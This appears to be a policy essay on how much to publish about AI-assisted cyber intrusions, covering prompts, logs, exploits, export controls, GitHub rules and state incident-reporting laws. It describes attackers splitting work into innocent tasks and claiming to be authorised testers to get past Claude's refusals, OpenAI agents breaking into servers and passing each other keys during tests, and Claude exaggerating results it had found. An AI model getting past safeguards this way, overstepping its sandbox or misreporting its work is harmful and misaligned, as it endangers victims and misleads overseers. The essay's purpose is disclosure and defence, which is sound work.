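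The lack of a known copycat attack is weak evidence that the accounts were safe to publish. An attacker who had only read the timeline would leave no code for analysts to match, as with Conti's manuals. The methods were also old, so an intruder who used them could have learned them elsewhere. Reuse can also take years, as it did with the CIA's Hive. Reuse of the agents' own tools would be easier to spot, since at least one security company has copies to compare.

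### Prompts and logs as usable text

An exploit usually looks different from a description of it, but a prompt is written in ordinary language, like a description. If pasting a prompt into a model makes the model carry out an attack, the prompt is an attack tool. An incident report that quotes the prompt in full therefore publishes that tool, even if the report contains no code.

Paraphrasing the prompt may not remove much that an attacker could use. Chen and colleagues found that small changes in wording can get past most refusals, so a reader who knows which excuse worked can try different versions until one succeeds. Paraphrasing an exploit for a memory flaw removes more, because it leaves out the exact positions in memory, which took skilled people weeks to work out in the BlueKeep case. A prompt's precise wording matters more when the prompt is long and tells agents how to divide up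 an intrusion, because the prompt then does the same job as part of a program like ARTEX.

How long a prompt stays dangerous depends on who runs the model. The developer of a hosted model can block the prompt for every user at once, much as Hugging Face closed the flaw on its own servers. No one can do that for copies of an open-weight model. Before publishing a prompt, a developer could check whether it also works on the leading open-weight models, and withhold it if it does.

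Logs cause a similar difficulty because many of their lines are commands that could run again. Hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained real attack commands, exploit payloads and details of the agents' control channel. noze identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have their own model ready before an attack, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to it-daily. That approach relies on knowing who is asking, since a victim and a criminal may submit the same payload. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) also warned security teams not to assume that their tools will work on an attacker's real files.

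A company can remove the passwords, addresses and payload before publishing part of a log. This protects the victim of that attack but protects others less well, because a line that exploits a flaw may work against them with only a new payload, which a language model may be able to write. Hugging Face's fragments would have been much riskier if they had worked on software that thousands of other companies had yet to update.

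OpenAI's agents also used each other's messages as tools. On 9 July one of them posted a key and complete instructions for breaking into a server that ran code for another security test. OpenAI's table records the first successful use of the server about five hours later. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands there within half an hour. The two companies may have been looking at different sessions. Agents in separate tests also repeated methods that others had used on Hugging Face's servers. Only some of the messages contained code, so we can't tell from the incident how much the written instructions achieved by themselves, though an agent that can write its own code needs less of it from a message.

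### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic published much less about the spying campaign that it disclosed in November 2025. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions in each attack. Anthropic described the stages of the campaign and the types of tool involved, and admitted that Claude had exaggerated some results, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Its report included no indicators of compromise and none of the attackers' prompts.

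Security researchers objected that other companies could not use the report to search their networks for the same intruders, and that outsiders could not check Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI had done. Some suspected the report was partly marketing, since Anthropic also used it to recommend Claude for defence.

Leaving out the indicators may not have weakened defence much. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could have received technical details in private. The attackers also relied mainly on common open-source tools, which many security products already recognise. But organisations that Anthropic had not identified as targets had no way to check for themselves whether they had been attacked.

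The objection about evidence is stronger. The figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from Anthropic's reading of its own records. The Hugging Face case shows why outside review helps. METR's investigators, who had access to the agents' reasoning, gave a different main motive from the one the two companies had given. Indicators such as file hashes would not have settled the question about Claude on their own, because they do not show whether a person or a model chose the next step. To determine that, an outsider would need the prompts and the model's replies.

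Anthropic did reveal that the attackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they worked for a security company doing authorised tests. A similar excuse later worked for ARTEX's users, but it is so obvious that they probably didn't need Anthropic's report to think of it. The exact prompts would have helped other developers test whether the same excuse worked on their models, and Anthropic could have shared the prompts with them privately.

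### Reasons for holding back

The organisations in the Hugging Face case left out details for several reasons, only one of which was to protect the public from attackers. Hugging Face removed live credentials and the names of its machines, which could have helped someone attack it again. OpenAI used "Organization 1" in place of the name of a storage company where the agents had used a customer's account. Some details were only delayed. Fortune (2026) was still waiting for key dates on 29 July, and OpenAI supplied a detailed chronology in a report four weeks later. The report also included facts that embarrassed the company, such as that its staff had looked into an alert about the same kind of test on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop the run.

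OpenAI had a commercial reason for limiting what METR could publish. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. Large samples of a model's reasoning could help a competitor train its own, but another 70 short excerpts probably would not have made much difference.

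METR put paraphrased reasoning in special brackets and explained these limits. It also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing. In most redacted reports, they can't tell whether material was removed to protect a victim, a trade secret or the company's reputation.

Outside checks of the incident were still incomplete. In its article on the July timeline, noze pointed out that Hugging Face was the victim and that no independent forensic team had confirmed its account. METR's later review did not provide that confirmation, because it dealt with the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

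Critics of withholding also have to consider that OpenAI and Hugging Face could have published far less. Akamai praised both for their candour and said that most companies in their position would have released three paragraphs and a legal review. METR wrote that a report on a serious incident could discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators next time, and that this concern had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to see the records would have less reason to make that compromise.

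## Rules for deciding what to publish

Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each decided for themselves what to leave out of their reports. A general rule would be easier to apply, and outsiders could check whether a publisher had followed it. The cases so far suggest four possible rules, but each leads to the wrong decision at least once.

### Four rules tested on past cases

The simplest rule is for a publisher to withhold code and release prose. This would have kept EternalBlue off the internet. But it would also have allowed the written explanation of Kaminsky's DNS flaw, which programmers turned into an exploit in two days, and it would allow any report to quote a working prompt. It would also hold back detection rules like FireEye's, which look like code, even though defenders need them and no one can attack with them.

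Sorting by function means withholding anything an attacker can run or use directly, in any format. This rule correctly blocks the prompt and allows the detection rules. But it would also have blocked the source code of Hive, the CIA's control system, which could not break into anything. Language models make the rule hard to apply. CVE-GENIE turned about half the vulnerability catalogue entries it tried into exploits. If text counts as a tool whenever an agent can act on it, those entries would be withheld, and system owners would no longer learn what to update. Not counting such text as a tool would mean ignoring what agents can do.

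A publisher could instead estimate how much work attackers would still have to do and how many people could do it, and withhold the material if too many could. This rule gives the right answer for Kaminsky's flaw and for Hive. But the estimates can be badly wrong. Specialists expected a public exploit for BlueKeep within about a week, and it took 115 days. The rule also leaves out the benefit to defenders. The React2Shell advisory and patch left so little work that attacks began within hours, so the rule would have meant withholding both. Website owners would then have had no protection against anyone who found the flaw independently.

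The last rule is to wait until the flaw is fixed. Hugging Face's timeline meets this rule, because the company had already closed the flaws in its own servers. But Microsoft had patched the flaw EternalBlue used 31 days before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so the rule would have permitted the release that led to WannaCry. To prevent that release, "fixed" would have to mean that most owners have installed the patch, which never happens for some products. No one was going to patch most of the cameras Mirai infected, and their owners needed to hear about the factory passwords anyway.

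| Material | By format | By function | By remaining work | By whether the flaw is fixed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of Kaminsky's flaw | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Publish | A public exploit in two days |
| Written accounts of Mirai | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold | No rival botnets seen until the code came out |
| EternalBlue | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Publish | WannaCry in 28 days |
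| Hive's source code | Withhold | Withhold | Publish | No flaw to fix | First known reuse after almost five years |
| React2Shell advisory | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Publish | Attacks within hours, but owners could update |

The best starting point is how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting the item, provided the publisher compares the work it saves attackers with what it lets defenders do. How far the flaw has been fixed affects both. Whether the item is code or a written account is only a rough guide. The comparison also works better for separate items than for a whole report, since one report may contain both a harmless date and a dangerous prompt.

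### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on tools connected with "intrusion software", roughly, software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. One aim was to control spyware such as FinFisher, which its maker sold to governments. Just Security pointed out that such a control was hard to word without also covering vulnerability information and programs that update themselves.

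According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the first American draft of the controls would have covered proofs of concept, and the Commerce Department withdrew it after many objections. Virus Bulletin was more concerned, in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), that the international wording could stop researchers from reporting flaws across borders or sharing the software that controls botnets. In 2017 the Wassenaar members added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Katie Moussouris, who took part in the negotiations, wrote in The Hill that the aim was to avoid disrupting internet defences.

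US export controls now in force distinguish between an exploit and the software that launches it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that an exporter may need a licence for software specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and for unpublished know-how about developing it. These controls do not cover exploits themselves, descriptions of attackers' tactics, or warnings that a product has a flaw, although separate rules may cover military exploits. A company might therefore need a licence to sell a launcher like Fuzzbunch abroad but not to sell an exploit like EternalBlue.

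The exemptions depend on who receives the material and why. A researcher can send know-how about an exploit without a licence to a foreign company that will fix the flaw. The exemption doesn't cover recipients who have no part in the fix. Exports of controlled tools to the governments of certain countries, including China, need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure.

The export rules don't apply to published software. Anna-senpai would have needed no licence to post Mirai's source code. Releasing CVE-GENIE to everyone didn't require one either, though selling it privately abroad might have. This exemption is reasonable for controls aimed at companies that supply governments, but it means the rules give no guidance to someone deciding whether to publish a tool, even though publishing makes it available to the most people.

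### GitHub's policy

GitHub changed its rules after a dispute in 2021. Vumetric's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits* (2021) reports that members of the security community objected when the site removed proof-of-concept code for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Many people suspected that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had asked for the removal. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* reports that GitHub maintained its policies barred exploits for flaws that criminals were already attacking. GitHub revised the rules after a month of public discussion, and its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) presented them as a way to encourage "dual-use" research, which can serve both defenders and attackers.

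GitHub's current policy allows people to post exploits and malware for research. It forbids them to use the site to directly support an attack, for instance by delivering malware to victims or controlling hijacked machines. If attackers are using a research file on the site in a very widespread campaign, GitHub may restrict that copy, usually by making visitors log in. It removes files only as a last resort and doesn't try to purge other copies.

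Whether a file counts as a tool under this policy depends on how people use it. GitHub may allow code on its main site but not allow the same code on npm, its store of installable packages, because it considers npm a place for running code rather than studying it. ARTEX would have been hard to restrict on these grounds. Its developer had released it for authorised tests, and attackers ran it on their own servers, so GitHub delivered nothing to their victims.

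### Code as speech

American courts have considered whether the First Amendment's protection of speech limits the government's power to restrict the publication of code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to put an encryption program online. The government treated this as an export that needed a licence, although it let people send the same code abroad printed in a book. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. They reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so officials could not have such wide power to stop them from publishing it. The ruling is influential but not binding, because the court later withdrew it in order to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

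In 2001, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* had the opposite outcome. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Another federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order to take the program down. The judges said the copyright law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not the information it conveyed to readers.

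The *Corley* decision is close to the function rule, and its reasoning could extend to prompts. A prompt is ordinary English, so there is a strong argument that it is speech, but a court might still let the government restrict one that sets off an attack. The argument is weaker for model weights under the reasoning in *Bernstein*, since no one reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. Neither case settled these questions. Both concerned what a government may forbid, and companies and researchers remain free to withhold material.

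### Whether AI research favours attackers

AI researchers took many of their ideas about publication from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the security term for telling a vendor about a flaw before making it public. Its critics used arguments from the same field. The team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, argued that malicious groups could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

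Shevlane and Dafoe responded that the comparison often fails because many misuses of AI exploit features of social life that are harder to patch than a program. In one case they cite, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up and which no software update can change.

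They also doubted that automatic detection would solve the problem. When Grover's makers removed the fake articles their detector could recognise, the rest were harder for it to catch until they retrained it. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. Even a good detector may be impractical, since catching synthetic voices might mean monitoring everyone's calls and interrupting some genuine ones.

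Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so they were not arguing that researchers should withhold all such work.

The AI-generated abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation found support their argument, because no patch prevents anyone from making them. The argument applies less well to hacking, because a vendor can patch a flaw in a program whether a model or a person found it. But models may find flaws faster than owners can install the patches.

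Incident reports also differ from research into new abilities. Developers can fix hosted models centrally, which Shevlane and Dafoe list as a condition that favours defenders. METR's finding about unsolvable tasks, for example, mainly helped developers. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is therefore a stronger reason to withhold model weights than to withhold an explanation of what went wrong.

Another common reply is that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a government or an industry body, but a single company can't make its competitors withhold their work. Because open-weight models are so close behind in hacking ability, a company that withholds alone may gain only a few months.

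### What developers must tell the authorities

Three American states have passed laws that require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, it covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
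- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

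Under these laws, a developer therefore might not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if no one was hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote that the Hugging Face intrusion was arguably not reportable either, because it injured no one, it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company, and the link to mass harm was remote. They want developers to report thefts of weights and losses of control before anyone is harmed.

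In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. The EU terms in the table come from a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and the Illinois terms from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois start date.

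| Place | Usual deadline | What the report must contain | Summary of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short statement, and whether it involved internal use of a model | Anonymised, yearly from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | The same | Anonymised, yearly from 2028 |
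| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours, on a similar test | Date, why it qualifies and a short statement, with a question about internal use on the state's form | Anonymised, yearly from 2029 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's part in it, root cause and corrective action | Not covered in the institute's summary |

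In all three states, a developer must warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

The state laws let developers decide whether to publish an account of an incident, and they exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that California's legislators and governor may receive the reports, possibly without details that the company calls trade secrets. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted outside audit each year, but the audit covers whether the company followed the law, not individual incidents.

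An incident report with only a date and a short statement would give an attacker almost nothing, but it would not give officials much either. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had and how long the company took to notice. They want authorities to have the power to investigate and to warn other companies that may be vulnerable. They accept that information hazards are a real concern, but point out that outside experts analysed the Hugging Face intrusion well because the discussion was public.

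More detailed reports would be risky even if unpublished, because an intruder could steal them from the agency that holds them, as someone stole the NSA's tools. The agency could limit this risk by asking for causes and dates but leaving working exploits with the vendor.

When a developer redacts the safety documents it has to publish, California and Illinois laws require it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. The same duty would improve public incident reports, but it doesn't apply to those a company publishes voluntarily. METR partly met this standard by explaining the limits on its Hugging Face report.

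### An invented incident report

Suppose a criminal gets a hosted AI model to attack a file-transfer program that 4,000 organisations run on their own servers. The model finds an unknown logic flaw in the program's login check and writes an exploit. The criminal uses it to copy the records of 12,000 patients from a clinic. Investigators later recover the exploit, the logs and the weights of a small model that the criminal had trained to find similar flaws. The AI developer reports the flaw to the program's vendor, which needs 20 days to prepare a patch, and neither company knows of another victim.

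| Item | Decision | What the developer can release instead, or first |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Publish | |
| Harm | Publish | The number and type of records, without the clinic's name unless it agrees |
| Cause | Publish in general terms and delay the details | "A flaw in a business program" |
| Component | Delay until the patch is ready | A private report to the vendor |
| Prompt | Withhold | A paraphrase, with the full text for other developers |
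| Log | Delay, then publish an edited version | A short timeline |
| Exploit | Withhold | Detection rules and a program that checks for the patch |
| Weights | Withhold | A description of what the model can do |

Publishing the date of an incident and the harm it caused saves an attacker no work. Other organisations can use the date to search their own logs for the same period, and patients need to know if someone has their records.

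Describing the cause takes more care because logic flaws are easy to exploit from a description. The first report should therefore say only that the cause was a flaw in a business program. When the patch comes out on day 20, the developer and the vendor should name the program and the affected versions. Owners need to know what to update, and a skilled attacker can find the flaw by studying the patch anyway.

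The full explanation can wait until most owners have updated. If 85 percent update within 30 days of the patch, the other 600 organisations remain exposed. Waiting longer helps them only if they are still installing the update. By then, other security researchers will probably want the explanation so they can look for the same mistake in similar programs.

If a second victim appears before the patch is ready, the developer should immediately name the program and advise owners to disconnect it, because secrecy offers little protection once attackers are using the flaw. Cisco did something similar in 2017, when it told customers to turn off a remote-login service and released a patch two months later.

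In the first part of the prompt, the criminal claims to be an authorised tester, an excuse so familiar that the developer can safely paraphrase it. The second part is a long set of instructions for dividing an intrusion among a group of agents. The developer can block these instructions on its own service, but in tests they also worked on two open-weight models, which no one can correct. The developer should therefore withhold the exact text permanently and share it privately with other developers. A channel for this may already exist, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, although the Future of Life Institute found few details about how it works. If the instructions had worked only on the developer's own model, it could publish them after blocking them.

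The developer should never publish the passwords or patient data in the log, and should treat any line that exploits the flaw like the exploit itself. It can release the rest after the patch. The order of the agents' actions and the warnings the clinic missed would help even organisations that have never used this program.

The exploit should stay private even after the patch is released, because it would let far more people attack the 600 servers that remain unpatched. Small clinics could instead run a program that checks for the patch without breaking in. An agent may rebuild the exploit from the full explanation for a few dollars, so withholding it mainly gives owners more time to patch. If someone else publishes a reliable exploit first, the developer has little reason to keep withholding its own.

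The criminal's model is more dangerous than the exploit because no single patch would make the model harmless. The developer could give it to a government testing institute, or let vendors use it under supervision to search their own programs for flaws.

### Substitutes and their limits

Detection rules are a good substitute when they describe traces that an attack leaves behind, as FireEye's did for its stolen tools. They are less safe when the attack is a single web request, because a rule precise enough to recognise the request may also show an attacker how to write it. In the invented case, the developer could publish a rule that detects bulk copying of records, and give the more precise rule only to security companies until owners have installed the patch.

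A cryptographic hash can help when readers doubt an account that leaves out its evidence. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same string, but no one can practically recover the file from the string or construct a different file that produces it. The developer could publish the hash of its exploit on the first day and release the exploit years later, when no one runs the old version of the program. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer had that file on the first day.

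Short texts need extra protection. If the developer published the hash of a one-line prompt, an attacker could hash millions of likely prompts until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it, and keeping that string secret until it releases the text.

A hash proves that the developer had a file, but not that the exploit works or that the log is genuine. An independent tester could check the exploit by running it privately against a patched and an unpatched copy of the program. If it breaks into only the unpatched copy, the tester can publish that result with the hash. Readers would still have to trust the tester, but they would no longer depend entirely on the company's description of its own incident.
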